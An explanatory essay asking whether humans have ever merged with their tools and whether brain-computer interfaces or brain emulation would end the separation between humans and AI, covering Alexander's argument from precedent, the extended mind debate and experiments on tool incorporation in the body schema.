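# Have humans ever merged with their tools, and would brain-computer interfaces end the separation between humans and AI?

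## The disagreement over whether humans and AI will merge

Human-AI merger is the idea that people will join with artificial intelligence closely enough to work as one system, most likely through a device in the brain. Technologists have forecast it since at least 2005, and some now back companies meant to bring it about. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagrees. "In millennia of invention, humans have never before merged with their tools," he wrote in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), and he expected AI to be no exception.

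A reader replied in the comments that Alexander had left out the possibility that human minds might one day run on computers. A person would then be software, like the AI, and joining them would take no surgery. If that is right, humans and AIs will live side by side as separate kinds of thing only temporarily.

### Who proposes merger, and why

Most proposals depend on a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain from a computer, or does both. A recording device might let a paralysed person move a cursor by intending to move it, while a stimulating device might produce a feeling of touch when nothing has touched the skin. Merger with an AI would presumably need a two-way interface, one that both records and stimulates, because the AI has to pick up what the person is thinking and send something back.

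In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and something close to a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). He wants to expand the human mind. He told Science Friday that the brain's limited size keeps people from getting smarter, and he stood by 2045 as the year of the change. Publishers Weekly's review of his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes him describing interfaces that extend the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that handles much of language and reasoning, with "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. According to PC Gamer, he expects these interfaces to end up as nanobots, molecule-sized robots, rather than chips. They would enter the brain through the capillaries and help expand human intelligence a millionfold.

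Elon Musk's case for merging with AI starts from fear of it. According to the blog The Question Concerning Technology (2017), he had decided by 2017 that nobody could stop superintelligent AI and that people could hope at most to be its well-treated pets, so they had better join it. His company Neuralink would develop an implant, which the writer Tim Urban called a "wizard hat", to link the brain wirelessly to a customised AI in the cloud.

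Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a more general version of much the same worry in *The Merge*, a blog post of December 2017. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humans might serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a larger one) and then fade away. The merge could involve electrodes in the brain, or everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot. Altman thought it had already begun, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. Hudson (2017) replied the same month that he was fairly sure it had not, and that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring humans with them.

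Altman still held the idea in June 2025, when he wrote that "the merge happens slowly" in an essay reported by TechRadar. Two months later he was preparing his own BCI company, Merge Labs. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* describes it as a direct rival to Neuralink, valued at $850 million before it had fully launched. When he said in May 2026 that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them, The Nation (2026) cited his 2017 post against him.

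Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, mainly wants people to stay in charge. In his essay "My techno-optimism" (covered in Fortune, 2023), he argued that a BCI would cut the time each exchange between human and machine takes from seconds to milliseconds. He hoped that this would leave humans with "meaningful agency" over the world, FXStreet (2023) reported. He saw uploading, the transfer of human minds to computers, as a later step on the same path.

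### The argument from precedent

At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Some followers of effective accelerationism, an online movement for the fastest possible technological progress, also say they have no attachment to biological humans. This disagreement led Alexander to ask what would have to be true for him to accept AIs as humanity's successors. In his hopeful scenario, the AIs resemble people, some humans merge with them into "new forms of cyborg life", and the AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy together. In his bleak scenario, an unconscious machine kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between. He thinks how bad it would be depends on whether the AIs are conscious, whether they exist as distinct individuals, whether they care about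 art and philosophy, and whether humans merge with them. He is most confident in his answer about merger, which he expects will "not" happen "by default".

His reasons form the argument from precedent:

- P1. In millennia of invention, humans have never merged with their tools. Nobody merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops, though surgeons could have implanted some of them.
- P2. AI is harder to merge with than ordinary tools are.
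- P3. A combination of a human and an AI would soon be worse than an AI alone.
- Conclusion: humans will not merge with AI by default.

If people had never merged with their tools simply because they lacked the means, we could learn little from history about what they will do once they have the means. Alexander mentions surgeons in P1 to show that, for some tools, people have had the means for a while. A surgeon could put a gun in somebody's arm, but nobody asks for it because it is "just a terrible idea". P1 therefore contains both an observation about the past and an explanation of it, which is that people gain nothing from merging with a tool they can pick up and put down.

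The disagreement is also about what counts as merging. Nelson (2024), in *Merging with Artificial General Intelligences*, replied to Alexander the next day that brains merge with outside things all the time. For example, someone who cannot work out where a museum is can do so immediately with a map, but loses that ability when the map is taken away. Nelson considers this a low-grade merger and thinks merging with an AI would differ only in degree. Alexander clearly means something more physical.

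P2 depends on a difference between merging with an AI and merely having a BCI. Alexander imagines a calculator inside the head that does the sum when the person thinks "add 7 + 5." He considers this working BCI not much better than a calculator in the hand. Merging with an AI would require engineers to rewire every section of the brain, to the point where it is unclear in what sense the brain still belongs to the same person.

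Even if engineers overcame all of that, P3 would remain. Alexander allows that a human joined to an AI might outperform an AI alone for perhaps ten years, as happened for a time in chess, but he expects that period to end before anyone can merge. This premise weakens some proposals more than others. Musk and Altman want merger so that AI does not leave humanity behind or fight it for dominance, and a combination that soon falls behind would be a poor defence. The premise matters less to Kurzweil's aim of making people far cleverer than they are now, because a person could become a million times cleverer and still be less clever than an AI.

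Alexander claims that merger will not happen "by default", meaning in the ordinary course of events, and that it will not produce a new master race. He does not rule it out entirely. He thinks that in the very far future, once AIs have solved the technical problems, some eccentric rich people might try to merge, and that they would end up slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone else.

Alexander goes on to imagine an alien fleet, more advanced than we are, on its way to kill humanity, and says he would resist it however cultured the aliens were. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force. If merger were likely, the question of how AIs would treat people would be partly settled, because many people would belong to both groups. Without merger, the outcome depends on what the AIs are like, and Alexander also doubts that AIs he would be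 comfortable ceding the future to will appear by default.

### The argument from emulation

The opposing argument involves replacing the living brain with a program. A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to capture everything important that goes on in it, build a model from the scan, and run the model. The result would be an emulated person, often called an "upload", who is either the original person in a new form or a copy. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain.

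The clearest statement of the argument is a comment under Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten. Another reader in the thread calls the commenter Vitalik, so this is probably Buterin, whose essay two months earlier had recommended BCIs first and then uploading. The commenter accepts Alexander's precedents as long as human minds stay in bodies and AI stays in silicon, but thinks uploading leads to the opposite conclusion.

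The commenter expects hardware good enough to run a human mind to arrive soon, leaving the quality of brain scans as the main obstacle. AI can sharpen almost any common type of low-resolution content, so it could also fill in what a brain scan misses. An AI-enhanced scan would then be about as faithful as a raw scan made some years later. The first uploads will therefore probably contain some details supplied by AI, which the commenter already counts as merging to a small extent. While filling the gaps, the AI could also adjust the brain slightly to improve traits that people want to improve. Once the brain runs on a computer, further connection becomes trivial because it only requires reading and writing bits. The commenter concludes that a future in which humans and AIs work together but remain separate is "inherently unstable".

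The steps about AI-assisted scanning would make an emulated person part AI from the first day, but the conclusion can do without them. Stripped down, the argument from emulation is:

- E1. A computer can run a human brain.
- E2. Once a computer runs the brain, a two-way connection between that brain and an AI is trivial.
- E3. Many emulated people would connect, for the advantage or because they want to.
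- E4. If many connect, the separation between humans and AI does not last.

The comment states E1, E2 and E4 in roughly these terms but only implies E3. A possible connection changes nothing unless people make it, so the argument needs a reason why they would.

mishka and Helm-Burger, in *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, come close to giving one. Nathan Helm-Burger wants to keep the two things in the title apart by means of a rule. A "digital human", in his sense, is an emulation that changes only in the ways a biological brain can change. It may not add neurons faster than a living brain would, and no outside process may monitor or adjust the ones it has. An emulation with an AI reading and writing its neural activity falls on the other side of the line, under merger, together with living people who have the equivalent implant. His partner in the dialogue,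 mishka, answers that a digital human would know perfectly well that breaking the rule could bring many orders of magnitude of enhancement. Only promises and technical barriers would stand in the way, "despite huge temptations". Helm-Burger is not sure that the restraint would hold, though he thinks it worth trying. He adds a pressure of his own: in a competitive economy, emulated people might edit themselves to want work more, and each new version, caring less about everything else, would find the next edit easier to choose.

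The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix predicted something similar for living people at the TED 2026 conference. He said a colleague will get a brain chip first, and others will hold out for a while, as they did with the smartphone, and then give in. He argued that "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026).

According to E4, a separate-humans future is not stable once many emulated people have connected. A separate-humans future is a long-run future in which unmodified humans and AIs both exist and remain clearly distinct. An unmodified human is a biological person with no device that exchanges signals with the brain for enhancement. Here, an arrangement is stable if it persists under competition, individual choice and new technology without constant luck. Unmodified humans might still exist, but there would also be a growing population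 that is part human and part AI.

The commenter concedes that AI on its own might advance too fast for the path from BCIs to uploading to keep up, and calls the matter "basically a race between those two". Nothing in the argument rules out AI winning.

### How far the two arguments conflict

Both arguments can be partly right. Alexander is mostly concerned with living brains and the years when people will first be able to attach machines to them, while the argument from emulation concerns brains that already run on computers. It could be that hardly anyone with a biological brain will merge with an AI but that emulated people will do so readily. The commenter fully accepts the first claim, and Alexander's point about eccentric rich people leaves a little room for the second.

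P3 is harder to confine to living brains because it doesn't depend on surgery. If a human contribution makes an AI perform worse, it may do so whether the human runs on cells or on chips. But P3 compares the merged person with an AI alone, while E3 compares the merged person with the same person unconnected. That person might gain a great deal from connecting and still be no match for the AI. The two sides cannot both be right about scale and timing, that is, about whether a few eccentrics merge long after AI has taken the lead, or whether so many people merge so early that there is no longer a clear line between humans and AI.

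## What counts as merging with a tool

According to P1, humans have never merged with their tools. Whether that is true depends on what "merge" means, and people use the word in several senses. In 2017, Altman used it loosely enough to cover an alliance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* quotes his hope for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Humans and machines could form such a team and stay entirely separate. According to the review *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, academics who write about joining humans and machines also differ. Some mean physical fusion with a prosthesis, while others mean only that the two coordinate on a task.

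An essay on the blog Hyperdimensional, *Humanity's Next Leap*, describes the coming merge as "a complex spectrum". That is better than treating it as all or nothing, but a tool can be very close to a person in one respect and distant in another. It helps to separate five grades of merger:

- Reliance: the person functions badly without the tool.
- Bodily incorporation: the person's brain handles the tool like a part of the body.
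- Implantation: the tool sits inside the body.
- Shared thinking: the tool does part of the person's cognitive work, such as remembering or calculating.
- A single mind: no separate agent remains on either side, and one agent has taken the place of the person and the device.

The list runs roughly from least to most drastic, but a tool can reach one grade without reaching the next. People with diabetes may rely on insulin without their brains treating the vial as part of the body. A fencer's sword may come to feel like part of the arm, but the fencer can still put it down. A pacemaker sits in the chest but plays no part in thinking. A calculator does an accountant's sums, but the accountant remains the only agent. A tool can also skip grades, as a paper notebook does when it stores what its owner would otherwise have to remember.

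No tool has reached the last grade, though something like it has happened in biology. In *The end of being human*, Hayles recounts the biologist Lynn Margulis's theory about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Their ancestors lived independently until other cells swallowed them, failed to digest them completely and eventually made them part of themselves, so that two organisms became one. Cells don't have minds, so this is only an analogy, but it shows that forming a single mind with a tool would require much more than using it a lot.

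### The replies to Alexander

Nelson told Alexander that brains merge with outside things all the time. By Nelson's test, a person has merged with something if taking it away impairs or disables the mental function that was using it. The smell of a childhood home passes this test, because some memories are hard to reach without it. So do the suit that makes its wearer feel confident in an office and the song that gets a fighter ready for a match.

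This is reliance, and it is very easy to achieve. Most human functions would suffer without floors, but nobody has merged with floors. Nelson also concedes most of Alexander's point by granting that few people have physically merged with technology except for medical reasons. His more interesting challenge is to ask why merging with an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be different. If the difference is that the AI might be conscious, he replies that people already internalise the voices of others. If the difference is that it would have its own aims, he replies that books and films already influence people's aims. But both replies are about influence. Somebody who hears their mother's voice whenever they cross a road has not become one agent with her, and more influence of the same kind would not obviously make them one.

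Readers who commented under Alexander's post offered spectacles, implants and sacred books as counterexamples. These belong to different grades of merging: spectacles are clearly a case of reliance, and implants of implantation. A sacred book is a more surprising choice, but it may be the best example of shared thinking. A devout reader may consult it before every serious decision, know where to find each passage and accept its contents without checking. According to one well-known theory, a book becomes part of a mind under almost exactly these conditions.

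### The extended mind

The extended mind thesis is the theory that objects outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave its classic statement in *The extended mind* (1998). They explain in a footnote that they are listed "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 1,000 milliseconds to turn a shape in their imagination, but only about 300 to turn it on the screen, including 200 to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers imagine a future player with a neural implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. They argue that the implant's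 work would clearly be part of the player's thinking, and that the button does the same work from outside the head. They conclude that a process in the world is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking when it happened in the head. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined a nearly identical case, a calculator that would not be much better in the head than in the hand. Clark and Chalmers also think the device's location matters little, but they conclude that the handheld device was already part of the thinking.

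The Tetris case concerns a process, but Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs can exist outside the head too. They describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, every explanation of his behaviour would need an extra step about the notebook, yet nobody adds a step about memory when explaining Inga's.

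The notebook qualifies because of how Otto uses it. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically believes what he reads there. Clark later restated these conditions as reliable availability, trust and easy access. In their 1998 paper, Clark and Chalmers also include a fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past, but they are less sure of it because people may acquire beliefs without noticing.

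Nelson's example of using a map to find a museum meets these standards less well. Clark and Chalmers write that if Otto consulted a guidebook just once, they would be much less likely to say he already had the belief. The map might still be part of a person's thinking while they read it, as the Tetris button is, but it would not be part of what they know.

One obvious objection is that Otto's connection to his notebook is worse than Inga's connection to her memory, because the notebook can be stolen and looking things up is slow. Clark and Chalmers answer that Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when drinking too much cuts her off from her memory for a while. They also imagine Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain. Lucy retrieves things less efficiently, but she still believes them. If they are right, a faster connection does not by itself make a tool part of the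 mind, so a BCI would not bring about a merger simply by being quicker than a keyboard.

The thesis also does not claim that two minds become one. Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple might store some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals, but each pair is still two people. The paper does claim that Otto himself extends into his notebook, so that interfering with it could be as serious as interfering with him. But the notebook never had aims of its own, and Otto is still the only agent.

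The title of Clark's 2003 book, *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, contradicts P1. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) cites the book for the idea that humans owe their distinctive success as a species to their ability to build and exploit extended systems of this kind. The 1998 paper had already suggested that language may have evolved partly for this purpose, and that the brains of children who learn with pen and paper develop in a way that complements those tools. If so, humans have always been good at joining with tools, contrary to Alexander's account of the history.

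### Whether being connected to a mind makes something part of it

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that a thing is part of a mind because it is connected to that mind in some special way. Nerves connect to the muscles they control but are not part of those muscles. If somebody always carried a rock, used it often and trusted it implicitly, the same reasoning would make the rock part of their memory.

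Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what goes on inside it. They propose that it has to involve "nonderived content", meaning representations whose meaning does not come from convention. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from how English speakers use them, whereas no one had to agree on what a pattern of firing in his brain should mean. Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains and tools process information on different principles. Their evidence is that a brain can use language, recognise faces under varied conditions and drive a car, while DVD players, digital cameras and personal computers cannot.

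Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding and denies that the objections succeed. Adams and Aizawa quote two of his answers and respond to them. The first concerns someone who pictures overlapping circles to solve a problem about sets. Clark argues that the overlap gets its meaning by convention but picturing it is obviously thinking, so not every part of a thought process needs nonderived content. Adams and Aizawa respond that they never required every part to have it, only that a cognitive process must have some. They also deny that the mental picture gets its meaning by convention just because the drawing does. Clark's second answer is that science may yet find principles that cover both Otto's notebook and Otto's memory, perhaps about how systems store, transform and retrieve information. Adams and Aizawa reply that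 DVD players also process information.

The joke about the pencil is the weakest part of the critics' case against the extended mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Nielsen defends the thesis by pointing out that the parts of a thing need not resemble the whole. Wax and a cotton rope can make up a candle, though neither is like a candle. Similarly, no single neuron knows arithmetic, and a pencil could belong to a system that does arithmetic without knowing any itself.

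The question remains which connected things are parts of the mind and which are merely connected to it. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so their own test is a proposal. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy, but they think this question underlies the charge. They answer that the mind extends across a connected system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for the meaningful activity in it. Someone who passes on a chatbot's answer and then blames the chatbot when the answer turns out to be wrong would struggle to meet that condition.

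The evidence about DVD players is also weaker now that software can hold a conversation, recognise a face and drive a car. Adams and Aizawa could reply that software works on different principles from the brain, and that its words have only the meanings people gave them. But they presented the boundary between brains and tools as an empirical fact that could have been otherwise, so a new kind of tool reopens the question.

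### Chatbots as part of the mind

Clark expected AI to fit the theory. In an interview that the education blogger Stephen Downes quotes, he said he thought people would get used to extending their minds with "more personalized A.I." His 2025 paper with Paul Smart and Robert Clowes is more cautious, though it is mostly about a different question, whether a language model can have an extended mind of its own. Smart and colleagues gave an OpenAI model access to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, and called the result Digital Andy. When someone asked it a question, an app found the relevant passages and added them to the model's input. The database is much like Otto's notebook, but the paper concludes that Digital Andy probably does not have an extended mind, because Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model depends on the app to retrieve passages. Clark,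 Smart and Clowes do not all agree on how much this matters, and newer models that can start a search themselves avoid the problem.

Two of their points also apply to people. First, they consider a version of Inga who looks up the museum's address although she could have remembered it, and they see no reason why her notebook should count for less than Otto's. So someone who could plan alone might still extend their mind by planning with a chatbot. Second, if the mind that extends is the one that asks for outside help and receives the result, a person who asks a chatbot a question extends their own mind. By the same reasoning, when an AI works through a long task alone and stops to ask a human for a decision, the human becomes an extension of the AI.

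Trust is the harder condition for chatbots to meet. Otto relies on his notebook without checking it, but a sensible person checks a chatbot because it makes mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". The paper prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders", for systems that add to a person's thinking without requiring the person to believe them automatically. It warns that the person's own ability may atrophy, and that whoever controls the extender can manipulate the person through it.

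The condition concerns what users actually do, not what they should do, so gullible users come closer to merging with their chatbots than careful ones. Clark and Chalmers anticipated something like this in 1998, when they wrote that the internet would probably fail their conditions unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". Very few people fit that description at the time. A chatbot would still fail the fourth condition because, like a colleague, it mostly tells people things that are new to them.

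Other philosophers have tried to describe a tool that contributes so much. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) coined "midtended" for processes that fall between a person's own intended creation and an extended process. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends the possibility that the characters people talk to in chatbots have minds, which arise as user and model each form a picture of what the other is thinking. If that is right, a long conversation with a chatbot might produce a second mind, and the user and chatbot would be further from forming a single mind than Otto and his notebook are.

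Whether a chatbot is part of someone's mind may not matter for every purpose. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) leaves the question open and argues that even if a chatbot is only scaffolding for someone's reasoning, disrupting it needs a justification in proportion to what the person loses. The question does matter to people who hope that merger will make them cleverer. Erler and Müller (2023), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, describe a common distinction between enhancing a person and giving them a useful tool. On that view, a calculator does people's arithmetic for them without making them better at it.

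### Which grades P1 denies

The table applies the five grades to eight tools. The entries for bodily incorporation are guesses based on how people use each tool, and only experiments could confirm them.

| Tool | Reliance | Bodily incorporation | Implantation | Shared thinking | Single mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | In battle | Perhaps, with practice | No | No | No |
| Car | Often | Perhaps, while driving | No | Only through its software | No |
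| Spectacles | Yes | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Pacemaker | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cochlear implant | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Borderline | No |
| Notebook | For Otto | No | No | Yes | No |
| Smartphone | Often | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Chatbot | For some people | No | No | Yes | No |

Tools that do some of a person's thinking stay outside the body, with the cochlear implant as a possible exception. It turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve, and it is hard to say where hearing ends and thinking begins. A BCI connected to an AI would combine a device inside the body with a tool that does some of the thinking.

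Alexander's examples show that P1, as he means it, does not rule out reliance, bodily incorporation or shared thinking. He would hardly deny that soldiers relied on their swords, and he takes it for granted that people do sums with a calculator in hand. Nothing he says about surgeons bears on whether a swordsman's brain treats the sword as part of the arm. Spectacles, maps and sacred books therefore do not refute P1. If Clark is right, "never merged" is the wrong phrase for a species that thinks with notebooks, but Alexander could choose another phrase and keep his argument.

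He does deny that humans have implanted tools in themselves or formed a single mind with them. The claim about implantation needs a qualification, because pacemakers and cochlear implants are tools inside people's bodies. It becomes more plausible if he restricts it to healthy people who want an advantage, and how far it then holds is a historical question. No one has formed a single mind with a tool, so P1 is true without qualification for that grade.

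Alexander shifts from one of these grades to the other. A gun in the arm would be implantation, but when he turns to AI in P2, he no longer counts a calculator in the head as merging. Merging now requires rewiring the brain until it is unclear whose brain it is. If implantation is enough, the calculator is already a merger and P2 exaggerates the difficulty. If merging takes a single mind, a gun in the arm would not be a merger either, and nobody wanting one is only indirect evidence about AI. He could reasonably answer that people who refuse a gun in the arm are unlikely to agree to have their whole brain rewired. But a gun in the arm shoots no better than a gun in the hand, while supporters of merger promise a share in a more capable mind. Until recently no tool had anything like a mind to share, so it is unsurprising that nobody has merged with one in the single-mind sense.

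## Whether the brain treats tools as parts of the body

Some of the readers who replied to Alexander argued from how it feels to use a tool. A driver senses where the edges of the car are, and a practised typist thinks about the words, not the keys. The essay *driving as a cyborg experience* adds that drivers have a personal space around the car, perhaps a metre on each side and 20 to 50 metres in front, and may say that someone following too closely is "up my bum". According to the sceptical review *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neurologists Head and Holmes had already suggested in a 1911 lecture that the brain's representation of the body can include any object that matters for our movements.

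A body representation is the brain's model of the body's size, shape, position and reach, which it uses to guide movement and locate touch. If a tool becomes part of that model, the person has reached the grade of bodily incorporation. But people can also become skilled with a tool without incorporating it. A driver's brain might represent the car as a separate object that it has learned to steer through gaps. Either explanation would account for why the driver avoids the gatepost and for the feeling of typing through the keys. To choose between them, researchers have to find out whether the brain handles a tool the way it handles a limb, and whether using the tool changes its model of the limb.

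### Rakes, grabbers and rods

Japanese macaques do not normally use tools in the wild, but they can learn to pull in food with a rake after two weeks of intensive training, according to a later account of this research, *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*. In *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, Iriki and colleagues (1996) recorded from neurons in monkeys trained this way. The neurons were in a region of the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, that combines signals from touch and sight. Many neurons there respond both to touch on the hand and to things seen near it. While the monkey used the rake, the area in which a sight could set off these neurons grew to cover the length of the rake, or all the space the monkey could now reach. The expansion faded when the monkey went back to fetching food by hand, according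 to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*.

Recording from neurons can show brain activity during tool use, which most other methods fail to do. But it shows what makes a neuron respond, and researchers still have to infer what that activity is for. The two patterns that Iriki and colleagues describe fit different explanations. If a neuron represents the rake as an extension of the hand, it should respond to things along the rake. If it represents the space within reach, it might respond to things anywhere in the newly reachable area, without representing the rake itself. Iriki and colleagues wrote only that the changes "may represent" the incorporation of the tool, and the review *From embodying tool to embodying alien limb* calls their evidence indirect. Monkeys also can't tell researchers whether the rake feels like part of their arm.

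People, too, respond differently to things near the tip of a tool they are holding, much as they do to things near their hands. Brown and Goodale (2013) proposed in *A brief review of the role of training in near-tool effects* that this effect depends heavily on knowing how to use the tool, which fits the view that the brain has learned a skill.

The best-known human experiments measured movement. In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema*, Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues (2009) had volunteers pick up a block with a mechanical grabber 40 centimetres long, and used infrared markers to track their reaching before and after. If the brain had added the grabber to its model of the arm, people should afterwards have moved their bare arm as though it were longer.

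People moved differently after using the grabber. In the first experiment, with 14 people, the hand reached its top speed later, the top speed was lower and the whole movement took longer. The way the fingers closed on the block did not change. Pointing also slowed down, although nobody had practised pointing with the grabber. A second experiment, with 18 people, gave much the same result. In a third, 17 people trained with a weight on the wrist that was as heavy as the grabber, and their movements did not change, so tiredness does not explain the effect. Finally, 12 blindfolded people used their left hand to point to places where an experimenter had touched their right arm. After using the grabber, they pointed as though the elbow and the middle fingertip had moved farther apart. The review *Tool-use* reports that people whose arms really are longer also reach in this slower way, which is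 consistent with the brain treating the arm as longer after grabber use.

*Tool use alters brain's map of body*, in The Scientist, quotes a critic, Arbib, who thought people might have slowed down because they felt less confident after putting the tool down. He also suggested that the blindfolded volunteers' pointing might have reflected a change in how they perceived space rather than their arm. Cardinali answered that people had used the grabber well from the start. Maravita, who also defended the result, said that only the measures linked to arm length had changed. Maravita's answer is stronger, because a loss of confidence would presumably have affected the grip as well. Arbib's point about space is harder to dismiss, although Cardinali and colleagues had kept the block within reach of the bare hand.

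Fast movements are good evidence because, as *Measuring embodiment* explains, a person who reaches quickly enough has no time to correct the movement on the way. The movement therefore depends on the brain's initial estimate and hardly at all on conscious judgement. But Cardinali and colleagues measured the bare arm after people had stopped using the grabber. They found a change in the brain's model of the arm, and inferred from it that the grabber had been part of that model. According to *The Embodiment of Objects*, the change also appears in only some tests of how people represent their arms.

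Even imagining tool use can change how people move. *Tool use imagery triggers tool incorporation in the body schema* reports that people who imagined grasping with a tool then moved their bare hand more slowly, while people who imagined grasping with the hand did not. The paper concludes that imagination may be enough to update the brain's estimate of the arm's length. But the slowing could equally mean that the brain had rehearsed a plan for reaching with something long and kept using that plan for a while.

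Luke Miller, a cognitive neuroscientist, got the idea for a more direct test while playing with a curtain rod at home. He noticed that he could tell where the rod had hit something without looking, according to Scientific American's *The Brain Senses Touch beyond the Body*. William James had made a similar observation about swords, one of Alexander's examples. James wrote that a duellist seems to perceive at the tip of his rapier, in a passage quoted in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*. In experiments published since 2018, Miller and his colleagues found that people could locate a touch anywhere along a rod, not only at the tip. Miller says they can do so even with a rod six metres long. In one version, described in *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools*, 38 people held a 60-centimetre rod with the arm out of sight. The paper argues that the brain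 works out the position of a touch on a rod as it does on a limb.

Miller's group also studied brain activity. *Somatosensory Cortex Efficiently Processes Touch Located Beyond the Body* (2019) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, and found that the brain locates touches on a rod and on the arm in similar stages. In *Alpha oscillations reflect similar mapping mechanisms for localizing touch* (2024), the pattern of brain rhythms across the scalp was almost identical for touches on the hand and on a tool. Unlike the grabber experiments, these studies measured the brain while the person was holding the tool. Some overlap is inevitable, however, because the rod's vibrations reach the brain through the skin of the hand. EEG also blurs together the activity of large areas, so it could miss a difference between hand and tool. And the brain might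 use the same processes to locate touch on the rod and the arm without treating the rod as part of the body.

Two unusual cases suggest that "incorporation" covers several things. In *Proprioception Is Necessary for Body Schema Plasticity* (2016), Cardinali, Brozzoli and colleagues tested a patient whose right arm had lost proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. After three sessions over two years, they concluded that the brain needs this sense to update its model of the arm. But in the 2019 EEG study, a patient without proprioception who could still feel touch responded to taps on a rod much as other people did, apparently by using the vibrations. A person could therefore feel through a tool even if the brain did not lengthen its model of the arm holding it.

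### Artificial hands and extra thumbs

A prosthetic hand should be the easiest tool for the brain to treat as part of the body, because it replaces a body part and its owner may wear it for years. But only 45 per cent of arm amputees choose to use their prosthesis regularly, according to *Is an artificial limb embodied as a hand?* (Maimon-Mor and Makin, 2020). Many designers assume that more would do so if the device felt like part of the body. Maimon-Mor and Makin used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to test whether users' brains represent prostheses as hands.

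Researchers scanned 32 people who were missing a hand and 24 people with two hands while showing them pictures of hands, tools, cosmetic prostheses that look like hands, and working prostheses such as hooks. They compared activity patterns in a visual area that responds strongly to bodies. In two-handed people, cosmetic prostheses produced a pattern like that for hands, and hooks produced one like that for tools. In prosthesis users, the patterns for the two kinds of prosthesis were more like each other and formed a category of their own. Both should have moved towards the pattern for hands if users had incorporated their prostheses as hands. The separate category was more distinct in people who used a prosthesis more (a moderate correlation of 0.43). In the 26 users who also saw pictures of their own prosthesis, it produced a pattern less like that for hands than a similar device did in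 two-handed people.

This result fits neither explanation well, since the users' brains did not represent the prosthesis as a tool either. An earlier study by the same group, *Artificial limb representation in amputees*, had found that heavier users showed more activity in hand-selective visual areas when they looked at prostheses. The later result suggests that the brain can use those areas for a prosthesis without representing it as a hand. Maimon-Mor and Makin allow that the brain might represent it as another kind of body part. They also point out that their volunteers were looking at still pictures, so areas that plan movement might represent the device differently. Imaging studies of tools generally have this weakness, since they can show which things the brain distinguishes, but usually while the person is lying in a scanner and not using the tool.

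How people use a prosthesis outside the scanner is consistent with this. In *Talking with Your (Artificial) Hands*, Maimon-Mor, Obasi and colleagues (2020) used motion sensors to record people's movements while they talked. People with one hand gestured as often as everyone else, but they made more and bigger movements with the intact hand than with the prosthesis.

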